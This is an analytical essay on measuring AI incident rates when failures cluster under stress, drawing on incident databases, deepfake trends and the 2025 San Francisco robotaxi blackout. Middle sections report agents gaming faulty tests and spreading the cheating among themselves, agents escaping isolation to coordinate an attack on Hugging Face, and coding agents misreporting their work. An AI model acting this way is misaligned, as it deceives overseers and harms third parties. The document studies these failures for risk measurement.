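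An analyst can correct for having too little data from stressed conditions, as long as some exists. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes weighting each class of test results by how often that class occurs in operation. For example, a driving system might fail in 20 of 9,900 tests in normal weather and 4 of 100 in storms. The raw failure rate is 0.24 per cent. If storms make up 5 per cent of actual driving, the weighted rate is 0.39 per cent. That estimate is much closer to the truth, but about half of it comes from four failures. Without any storm tests, the analyst would have no storm failure rate to weight.

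All these bounds assume that each test is an independent draw from the same conditions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) provides a way to check how much confidence remains if that assumption is in doubt. Under the assumption, it takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests to be 99 per cent confident that the probability of failure is below 1 in 10,000, a target in the assessment of Britain's Sizewell B reactor.

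### What clustering does to the worst day

If 1,000 AI systems each fail on 1 per cent of days, an average of 10 fail each day. If they fail independently, most days have between 4 and 16 failures, and the worst day of the year has about 20. Suppose instead that half of them fail together on one day in a hundred, and each fails on about 0.5 per cent of the other days. The average is still 10 a day, but an ordinary day has about 5 failures and the worst day has about 500.

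A 30-day window has a 74 per cent chance of missing the bad day. The analyst would then have 30,000 daily observations, but the estimate would be half the true average. Those observations cover many systems but only 30 days, and the risk varies between days rather than between systems. In this example, the correlation between two systems' failures on the same day is about 0.245. The standard correction divides the number of systems, k, by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation. By that measure, 1,000 systems watched for one day provide as much information about the average as four independent ones. Similarly, a bank with a million borrowers and five years of records has only five observations of the common factor in the Basel formula.

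Published estimates for AI models mostly leave out clustering, a limitation the papers acknowledge. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* tested four language models on about 90 risky prompts, repeating each prompt up to 100 times. Two of the models scored nearly the same (0.978 and 0.989) on a conventional test with three tries per prompt. With 100 tries, one of them, Gemma 3N E4B, failed 19.5 per cent of the time and the other, GPT-OSS 20B, failed 7.8 per cent of the time, where a failure was any answer that was harmful, incoherent or not a clear refusal. The paper warns that its uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if the queries are not independent.

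The expected number of failures is the number of queries times the average failure probability, whether or not the failures are independent. But that probability is estimated under one set of conditions, and the result doesn't show how many failures to expect on the worst day. For a given average, clustering also makes a short window less likely to contain any failures.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a more refined method for a related problem, failures too rare to show up in a small test. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to the worst query in a much larger set. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecast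 was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of the misuse cases.

Jones and colleagues forecast risk for far more queries than they test, but they assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They note that a developer can bring the two closer with data from a beta test, though this doesn't handle changes over time. If the test queries come from a calm month, the forecast covers many more queries but still assumes calm conditions.

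### Evidence that AI failures depend on one another

The best experimental evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code to suit particular ones, so an agent could pass them all only by cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

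Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Imitation accounts for only part of the rise from 7 to 94 per cent. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, and that sentence by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. In a cleaner comparison, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent in the model used for most of the experiments, from 9 to 86 per cent in a second and from 17 to 58 per cent in a third. In the notation above, m was between about 2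 and 10.

Catching a cheat did not always deter later agents. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. The share was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. No agent cheated in 3,055 attempts at a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

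An evaluator who tested these agents one at a time would find the 7 per cent cheating rate. At that rate, we would expect about one of 16 independent agents to cheat, and the chance of 15 or more cheating is practically zero. If all 16 had an accepted cheat in view, we would expect 15 to cheat. The "stress" here comes from the other agents and can arise without a crisis or an attacker. However, every task had a faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results therefore give some idea of m for one kind of work but none of s, because they don't show how often a first cheat appears and is accepted in real use.

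Something similar happened outside a designed experiment in July 2026. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The activity began on July 8, peaked on July 11 and had largely died down by the end of July 13. The agents' failures were not independent, since so many agents converged on one target within days.

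It is harder to say how much of this was contagion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been easy to persuade. METR also reports that the agents that went looking had usually been given impossible tasks by mistake, which is a common cause rather than one agent influencing another. Either explanation leads to clustered incidents, but an operator should respond differently to each, repairing the tasks to remove a common cause or isolating agents better to stop contagion. METR's records were also incomplete, and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they call those agents often unreliable.

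### Harm per incident

So far every incident has counted the same, but incidents may also do more harm under stress. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss as the product of the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the average severity of the harm. Stress can raise all three. An attacker makes failures more likely, overworked staff catch fewer of them before they do harm, and the harm may be more severe if the people affected have fewer alternatives.

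If the terms of expected loss rise together, multiplying their separate averages understates the loss. Suppose each incident in the chatbot example costs $1,000 in calm periods and $3,000 under stress, with equal use throughout. The expected loss per million uses is then $2,000 on a calm day and $120,000 on a stressed one, and it averages $7,900 over time. Multiplying the average rate, 3.9, by the average cost over time, $1,100, gives only $4,290. Bank rules avoid this mistake by averaging losses over defaults instead of over years.

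The combined effect is even larger in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, where an attack also raises the unrecoverable share of the harm fivefold. If the harm before recovery is the same, the expected loss is nearly 100 times as large in an attacked session as in an ordinary one, and the average loss over all sessions is almost four times the expected loss in an ordinary session.

Severity also depends on how quickly someone steps in. Srivastava and Sah cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty software on August 1, 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes before its staff halted the system. At that rate, nearly $10 million a minute, a further ten-minute delay because the right people were busy with another emergency would have cost almost $100 million more. The case involves conventional trading software and no outside stress, so it supports only the point about speed.

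### When the calm estimate is right, or too high

A calm-period estimate is accurate if the rate doesn't change under stress, however much use grows. It is also accurate, per use, if the operator suspends the system as soon as stress begins, as a robotaxi company might do in a blackout, because u is then zero and the stressed days drop out of the average. But if the chatbot's operator took two days to notice each nine-day episode and then shut the service down, the average would still be 2.4 per million, about a fifth above the calm rate.

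The bias reverses if the operator tightens safeguards enough to make the system safer than usual. For example, if extra human review cut the chatbot's rate to 1 per million during those 18 days, the average would be 1.95 and the calm figure of 2 would be slightly too high. Vaid found that a countermeasure can at least reduce the effect of stress. In the networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 12 per cent after three rounds when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30 per cent when they stayed silent. One of the six models, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

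Conditions that sound stressful may also leave a model's failure rate unchanged, or even lower it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* treats a higher "temperature", the setting that makes a model's answers more random, as a form of stress. Three of the four models tested failed about as often at every temperature, and the failure rate of GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8 to 3 per cent as the temperature rose. An evaluator has to measure m because a guess could get its size, and even its direction, wrong.

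A measurement window can also contain too much stress. This is likely when a company or regulator starts measuring because something has just gone wrong, or when the test set consists mainly of attacks. The 19.5 per cent failure rate for Gemma 3N E4B comes from prompts chosen for their risk, so applying it to all of a chatbot's traffic would greatly exaggerate the number of failures. Data from a stressed period can also become outdated. Once a developer has fixed the flaw that last year's attackers used, last year's failure rate overstates the danger from that attack, though not necessarily from new ones.

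## Do AI incident records show good and bad periods?

The number of entries in public records of AI incidents rises and falls, but few of these records can show whether AI systems were more dangerous in the months with more entries. Most entries come from news stories, so their number depends on how often AI systems cause harm, how much people use them, and how closely journalists are watching.

### What the databases count

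Anyone can submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors group reports of the same event into one incident. It held 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk by McGregor (2026), who heads the organisation that runs the database. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is more automated, using language models to sort stories from a news-tracking service. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents in the OECD monitor and 1,460 in the AIID.

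Part of that gap probably comes from how each database groups articles. The OECD's software looks for related articles within a rolling four-day window, so it can count a story that returns to the news a week later as a second incident. Its list also includes general articles about a type of harm.

In Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm, the measured increase from 2024 to 2025 depended heavily on the method. The OECD monitor contained 8 matching US entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold increase. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, a threefold increase. The AIID had two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the twelve covered at least 10,014 instances of harm, nearly all from two entries that described many cases at once. Counted by instances, the increase was more than 5,000-fold.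 From usage figures, the researchers estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, a 1.7-fold increase.

A count of recorded incidents, N, is the product of three quantities:

$$N = r \times E \times q$$

where r is the incident rate, E is exposure, and q is the share of incidents that reach the record. Suppose a chatbot fails in 2 of every 10,000 conversations and has 10 million conversations a month. It then causes 2,000 incidents, and if 1 per cent reach the database, the count is 20. If use grows by half and the share reported rises to 2 per cent, the count triples to 60, although the chatbot is exactly as safe as before.

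Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that the lack of exposure data is the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Driverless cars are the exception, because companies have to report crashes and record the miles the cars drive. Nearly all of the largest US companies use hiring software, but nobody counts the decisions it influences.

Santoro lists three possible denominators for AI incident rates in healthcare: every output of an AI system, every clinical decision that uses one, or every patient encounter in which a system is active. Whether a period looks bad can depend on which denominator is used. Suppose a hospital treats 500 patients in a normal month, its AI systems produce 100,000 outputs, and 10 patients come to harm. In a month with a flu wave, the hospital treats the same number of patients, but they stay longer, so the systems produce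 200,000 outputs, and 15 patients come to harm. The rate per patient rises from 2 to 3 per cent, while the rate per 10,000 outputs falls from 1 to 0.75.

### How attention can create or hide a cycle

Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incident reports rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more than all of 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny, and that journalists cover only a fraction of the harms people experience.

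Attention to incidents comes in bursts, and a burst can look like a stress regime, whereas steady growth in attention would only exaggerate the trend. Suppose driverless cars have 100 minor incidents every month, and journalists normally report 2 of them. After a fatal crash they report 8 a month for half a year, then go back to 2. The record shows a fourfold rise and a recovery, though the incident rate never changed. A drop in attention can also hide a real rise. If incidents double during a war or a pandemic while journalists have half as much time to cover them, the record stays flat.

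In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise paused its operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. A misleading rise in recorded incidents followed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two records from this period. In the AIID, incidents involving autonomous vehicles were slightly more frequent in the six months after the pause than in the six months before it. In the collision reports that California requires, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The rise in the AIID was too small to be statistically significant, but the AIID showed no fall in incidents even though a large fleet had left the road.

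### Six phases of an incident type

Abraham and colleagues took their approach from epidemiology, where officials often must act on late and incomplete case counts. They propose that each type of AI incident passes through phases, each calling for a different response, from monitoring to audits and mandatory reporting. They tried the scheme on autonomous vehicles and on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI.

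| Phase | Meaning | Autonomous vehicles, share of months | Deepfakes, share of months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents observed | 57% | 58% |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents at a very low rate | 0% | 0% |
| Rapid expansion | Incidents grow faster than use | 13% | 0% |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level | 10% | 0% |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue at a lower rate and with less severity | 20% | 42% |
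| Rare and mitigated | Controls keep incidents infrequent and mild | 0% | 0% |

To assign the phases, the researchers wanted to turn the raw count into something closer to a rate, which takes three adjustments. The first is for reporting delay. Incidents can be reported months after they happen, so recent months always look quieter than they were. The researchers estimated how long reports usually take and used this to scale up the latest counts. For example, if only a quarter of a month's incidents have normally been reported by now, they would multiply that month's count by four.

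They then divide by a measure of exposure and use Google searches to adjust for media attention. In the deepfake data, a month with one standard deviation more searches for "deepfake" had an estimated 88 per cent more incidents, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. A real wave of deepfakes may have caused some of those searches, in which case the adjustment removes part of the bad period it is meant to reveal.

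Finally, a rule assigns each month a phase based on how far the adjusted figure is from its own average and whether it is rising. The researchers could not apply the full procedure to autonomous vehicles. California's mileage data covered only December 2020 to November 2024, so the phases for earlier months are based on raw counts. The researchers also judged that bursts of media attention were too short to bias the vehicle series, which is hard to reconcile with what they found about Cruise.

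### The test against California's collision reports

Any company that tests autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report collisions to the state within ten days. Abraham and colleagues used these reports to check the news-based AIID from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had at most 4 incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to California.

The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so one explains only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in the other. Slow reporting does not explain this weak correlation. Assuming a two-month delay gave the best match, but the correlation was still only 0.199 and not statistically significant.

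The researchers next assigned phases to each series separately. The two agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The test is a little harsh, because the AIID had no incidents in 54 per cent of the months and California had collisions in every month, so those months could never match. Agreement was still poor in the remaining months, when the two series matched about a third of the time, compared with roughly a fifth by chance.

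An algorithm that detects lasting shifts in the average found three in the AIID series and five in California's. Only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024. California's other three shifts, in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, do not appear in the AIID series and probably reflect changes to testing during the pandemic and the suspension of Cruise.

The study treats California's reports as accurate, which is reasonable for the number of collisions. But it compares the number of collisions in news reports with the number in California's reports, without adjusting either for miles driven. When the pandemic took test cars off the road, collisions would have fallen even if each mile was as dangerous as before. The comparison therefore shows that news reports are a poor guide to the number of collisions, but it doesn't show how the danger per mile changed.

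For the four years with mileage data, the AIID contained 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The rate tended to fall, but the trend could easily be due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical analysis of incident databases is not enough and that experts should make the final judgement. To demonstrate, they read the AIID reports and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first reported incident in 2016, Cruise's first appearance in the record in 2022 and its exit in 2023. These choices are sensible, but the researchers made them after seeing California's data, and they assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe. An expert who starts from that assumption will find changes in the number of cars but miss changes in the danger per mile, which are what a stress regime would produce.

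### Spikes for cars, a lasting shift for deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues describe the autonomous-vehicle record as a series of crises and recoveries. After the fatal crashes of a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, the record moved into "rapid expansion" and returned to its baseline within 6 to 12 months. They suggest this is because a few identifiable companies run these vehicles. Uber suspended its testing within nine days of the 2018 death.

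This is the closest thing to a cycle in the public records, but the evidence for it is thin. The series contains 75 incidents in 128 months. If incidents had happened at random at a constant rate, about 56 per cent of months would have had none, and 57 per cent did. The researchers found that a simple random process fits the counts well. They also compared the six months before and after 17 events, such as crashes, new regulations and suspensions, and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. Of the nine events that should have raised the count, four were followed by a fall. The phases also depend on the choice of thresholds, since a small change to one threshold moves a fifth of all months between the two "endemic" phases.

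For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues report one lasting shift and no recovery. They used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and modelled the expected number in month t, μ, as

$$\ln \mu_t = \alpha + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 t^2 + \beta_3 M_t + \ln E_t$$

where M is search interest and E is exposure. Their risk signal is the logarithm of the actual count divided by the expected one, so it is positive when there are more incidents than media attention, exposure and the general trend would predict. The signal jumped in March 2022 and stayed 0.43 standard deviations above its average for 43 months, until the data ended. In the six-phase scheme this is "endemic and mitigated", as in the table, but the researchers prefer "unmitigated" because no intervention has been shown to reduce the risk structurally.

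They attribute the difference between deepfakes and cars to control. Thousands of people had copied the deepfake software before any regulator took an interest, and no company can recall it. If they are right, an incident record can recover only if somebody can switch the system off.

The exposure measure is weak, however. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers used stars, which are bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub. They added up the stars for eight popular deepfake and voice-cloning projects and halved each star's weight every 24 months to allow for tools going out of date. But a person can star a project and never run it, or make many deepfakes without starring anything, and the measure leaves out commercial image generators. If each user makes twice as many deepfakes as before, the rate per star doubles even if each deepfake is no more likely to do harm.

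The date of the main break also depends on the method. It moved to February 2022 or September 2021 under other settings for how quickly stars lose weight. The researchers link the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but in their appendix they associate Roop with the surge of 2023. When they allowed more breaks, the large jump came in January 2023, and the signal was back near its average from February 2025, even though that last period had the most incidents, 13.2 a month. It is unclear whether deepfakes had become less risky per use or the number of stars had grown.

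Reported deepfake incidents rose from well under one a month before March 2022 to 6.5 a month afterwards, and the rise has lasted. It is much less certain that the number of reported incidents per deepfake rose, or that it has stayed high.

### Rates with a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues use a less demanding method. They estimate harm and exposure in two periods and consider only the direction of change. If exposure is rising, they call the trajectory "escalating" when harm per exposure is also rising and "mitigating" when it is falling. If exposure is falling, they call the trajectory "concentrating" when harm per exposure is rising and "receding" when it is also falling. They call the trajectory "unclassifiable" when the evidence is too weak.

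A constant reporting bias cancels out when two periods are compared. If one incident in fifty reaches the record in both years, the ratio between the years is still correct. The bias doesn't cancel if attention to incidents changes, which is likely when a crisis begins.

Mandatory US crash reports for autonomous vehicles list 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The researchers estimate that the miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. The 2025 mileage is uncertain because they inferred it from the figures of one company, Waymo, whose market share could be 49 or 68 per cent. Those shares imply rates of about 4.4 and 7.5, both below 9.4, so the improvement is probably real.

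The researchers combined OpenAI's published figures with estimates of how many people use chatbots. They estimated that in 2024, about 60 per cent of conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm got a harmful or inadequate response, compared with 33 per cent in 2025. They assumed that users and models at other companies behave like OpenAI's, and they give a "mitigating" trajectory only a 59 per cent weight.

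Both rates fell over the two years, but neither comparison can show a cycle. The annual figure would not reveal a spike that began in March and ended in May, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

Developers could see such spikes in their own logs, but the rates they publish are mostly snapshots. Anthropic's paper *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with its Claude chatbot from one week in December 2025, looking for those in which the AI could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. This is a proper rate from a large sample, but a single week gives only a point-in-time estimate. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, such patterns became more common over time, for reasons the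 researchers couldn't determine.

Outside researchers have a longer series for coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and counted a failure when a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it did. From February 2025 to April 2026, failures per user message declined, while a growing share of failures involved agents breaking explicit instructions or misreporting their own work. Shifts in which tools people use could affect these shares, because broken instructions made up 49 per cent of failures in command-line tools and 32 per cent in code editors. The series again shows a trend, with no sign of a cycle.

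### The objection that AI risk has no cycle

A through-the-cycle estimate assumes that good and bad periods recur. Bankers can average over two recessions because borrowers in the next recession will probably behave somewhat like borrowers in the last one. But developers replace AI models within months, and the number of people using them keeps growing. If the risk keeps moving in one direction, an average over past years reflects conditions that no longer exist.

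Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of harmful or inadequate responses from OpenAI's models fell from about 60 per cent until July 2025 to 20 per cent in August and September and 8 per cent from October, as OpenAI changed its models. The 33 per cent average for 2025 is about half the rate at the start of the year and four times the rate at the end. An average over a longer period would be an even worse guide to 2026.

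The kinds of harm change too. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the AIID's entries, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The share of incidents caused by a lack of capability has fallen every year since 2021, while the share that people caused on purpose has risen. A ten-year average of this record would mix errors made by early systems with scams that use recent ones.

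An incident rate can fall from year to year and still jump in a bad week, so the objection is right about calendar averages but doesn't show that stress has no effect. Suppose a chatbot's calm rate halves every year, from 2 incidents per million uses to 1 and then 0.5, and attacks always multiply the rate by 20. The stressed rate in the third year is 10 per million, five times the calm rate in the first. Someone who looked only at the falling trend would badly underestimate the rate during the next attack.

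An analyst can make a through-the-cycle estimate without averaging over past years by weighting the rate under each kind of condition by that condition's expected share of use, as in the earlier example of a driving system in storms. The rates should come from the system now in use and the weights from a forecast, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that the future will resemble the past ten years.

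Re-weighting is fairly easy when the conditions differ in what people ask about. *Who's in Charge?* found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Suppose relationships make up 10 per cent of a chatbot's conversations, and the rate for everything else is 1 per cent. The average rate would then be 1.7 per cent. If a lockdown doubled the share of conversations about relationships, the average would rise to 2.4 per cent with no change in the model. The real increase could be larger, because the study also found higher rates among more vulnerable users, and a lockdown may make people more vulnerable.

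Data on stressed conditions are scarce for any one system, so developers could pool them, as banks do for portfolios with few defaults. If ten chatbots went through the same attack campaign, developers could use the logs to estimate how much the incident rate usually rises and how much this varies between systems, but not how much it varies between campaigns. Pooling also requires incidents with a known source, and Booth reports that more than a third of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) since 2023 involve an unknown developer. The companies' own logs would be better, but McGregor notes that accident records can be used in product-liability claims, which makes sharing them politically difficult.

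After each major change to a model, the developer would need to estimate both rates again. The calm rate is quick to measure on a popular service. The stressed rate is harder to measure, because the developer may replace the model before any episode of stress occurs. The developer could assume that stress multiplies the new model's rate by the same factor as the old model's. If that factor was 20 and the new calm rate is 1 per million, the stressed rate would be 20 per million.

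### Where the objection still holds

That assumption about the multiple is the weakest part of the reply. In Vaid's experiments on cheating agents, the multiple ranged from about 2 to about 10 across three models. If successive versions differ as much as those models did, a multiple from the old version could be wrong by a factor of five. Testing the new version under stress would help if the test resembles the stress it would face in deployment.

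The method also fails when a bad period doesn't end. The whole deepfake record averages about 2.9 incidents a month. An analyst who used that average as a forecast in 2025 would have expected less than half of the 6.5 a month recorded since March 2022, and less than a quarter of the most recent figure. The average is too low because it includes good years that may never return, so the recent rate is the better starting point, even though it is a point-in-time estimate. The EBA's rules for banks allow for lasting changes, but such a change is much easier to recognise after several years than after several months.

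Deliberate misuse is harder still, because the weights are unknown as well as the rates. Attackers don't report their attempts, and most failed attacks leave no public trace. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify either AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or deepfake investment scams. For the scams, complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000 in a year, but nobody knows how many people the scammers approached, so the number of victims per attempt could have gone up or down.

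## What happens to deployed AI systems in a crisis?

The best-measured case is the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. Robotaxis run by Waymo, the largest US operator, stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. Waymo and the city later filed accounts with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that licenses robotaxis to carry passengers. These accounts describe that day in detail, but Waymo keeps its rate of such incidents on ordinary days secret.

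### How the robotaxis got stuck

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes it first asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The checks had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published days after the blackout.

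They also seemed to work for the first five hours of this one. In its filing, Waymo (2026) reports that it detected the first dark signals around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them at first. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above usual. Remote staff fell behind, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or recalling them to depots.

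A small increase in requests can cause a large increase in waiting. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so 70 people can answer 140 a minute. They can keep up with 130 requests a minute, but at 160 the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 20 minutes there are 400 cars in the queue, and a new request waits almost three minutes. The number of long stops can therefore stay low through a series of small outages and then jump in a larger one. Waymo's experience of smaller outages was evidence only about outages that its staff could handle.

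Stuck robotaxis can also block others, as Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Someone may have to free one particular car before the rest can move, which is difficult if the software treats every car as independent. A resident told Fortune (2025) that he counted five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

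Tesla's ride service had a human driver in every car, and its representative told the California Public Utilities Commission that the outage did not interrupt its rides (*Prehearing Conference*, 2026). Tesla's fleet and routes differed from Waymo's, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it fits the explanation that shared remote staff were the bottleneck.

### What the stopped cars did to emergency services

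*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments, gives the city's evidence. An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and encountered a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers at 5:28, and at 5:55 they were still asking when help would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

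The hotline was a second human backup, and it was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. They were also answering about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day. There had been a warning during an emergency on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers had to call the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

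SFMTA's account also suggests that the trouble began before 5 p.m. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it before other crews could get in. The trouble continued after Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Suspending a robotaxi service brings the exposure to zero only once the cars are off the road, whereas a suspended chatbot stops answering at once.

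### How many stops, and compared with what

The California Public Utilities Commission had already defined the relevant event in its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). A "stoppage event" occurs when a car has stopped, can't proceed without outside help, and stays there for a set time. That time is 30 seconds for the fleet-wide totals that companies report and two minutes for the events they report individually. It is counted from when the car stops, even if the stop was routine at first.

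Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. In that period 829 of its cars drove there at some point, an average of 1.9 stops per car. After more than 96 per cent of the stops the car drove on by itself, and in the remaining cases somebody had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 such retrievals in its summary of a city hearing in March 2026. SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is roughly the number of stops, and only 829 cars were involved.

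The count of 1,593 stops includes some that had little to do with dark traffic signals, such as those where the car was stuck in heavy traffic or behind another stationary vehicle. Waymo adds that without an expert review of each stop, it can't be certain that the car needed the help it got. But the count leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes.

Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which shows that they could usually handle one. Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give the share of dark signals at which cars got stuck, because many of the stops happened elsewhere, and a car that waited three minutes at a dark signal and then drove on could appear in both figures.

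To calculate m, the ratio of the stressed rate to the calm rate, we would need the number of Waymo stoppages on an ordinary day. Waymo reports its stoppages to the California Public Utilities Commission every quarter but claims that they are a trade secret. At a Commission hearing on January 9, 2026, its lawyer argued that even the number of stops during the blackout was confidential, because it could help competitors infer how heavily Waymo uses its fleet. Three weeks later Waymo voluntarily disclosed that number but kept its trade secret claim over the quarterly reports, so regulators may be able to calculate m, but the public can't. Such secrecy is common in the industry. Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and none disclosed how often those staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

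The nearest public comparison is from the city's transportation agency, SFMTA, which found 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout and six on the previous Saturday, a ratio of 7. Because the counts are small, chance alone leaves a range of about 3 to 20, assuming the incidents were independent, which they were not. SFMTA doesn't give the hours for the earlier Saturday. If the six incidents cover the whole day, the ratio for equal hours would be higher.

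The ratio is also based only on reported incidents, so it has the same weakness as the news-based databases. Residents may have been quicker to complain about robotaxis during a blackout, which would raise the figure, but city staff were too busy to record everything they saw, which would lower it. The number of miles driven on either day is unknown. Seven roughly indicates how much more trouble the city noticed, but it is too rough to use as Waymo's stressed-to-calm ratio for stoppages.

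### Why a good crash record did not reveal the problem

Waymo reports 0.71 injury crashes per million miles through March 2026, compared with 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. In San Francisco the figures are 0.70 and 7.25. Waymo has since extended the analysis through June 2026, covering more than 270 million miles, and finds 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than for human drivers.

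*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an outside review by Understanding AI, looked at 78 serious crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026, a period that includes the blackout, and judged that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them.

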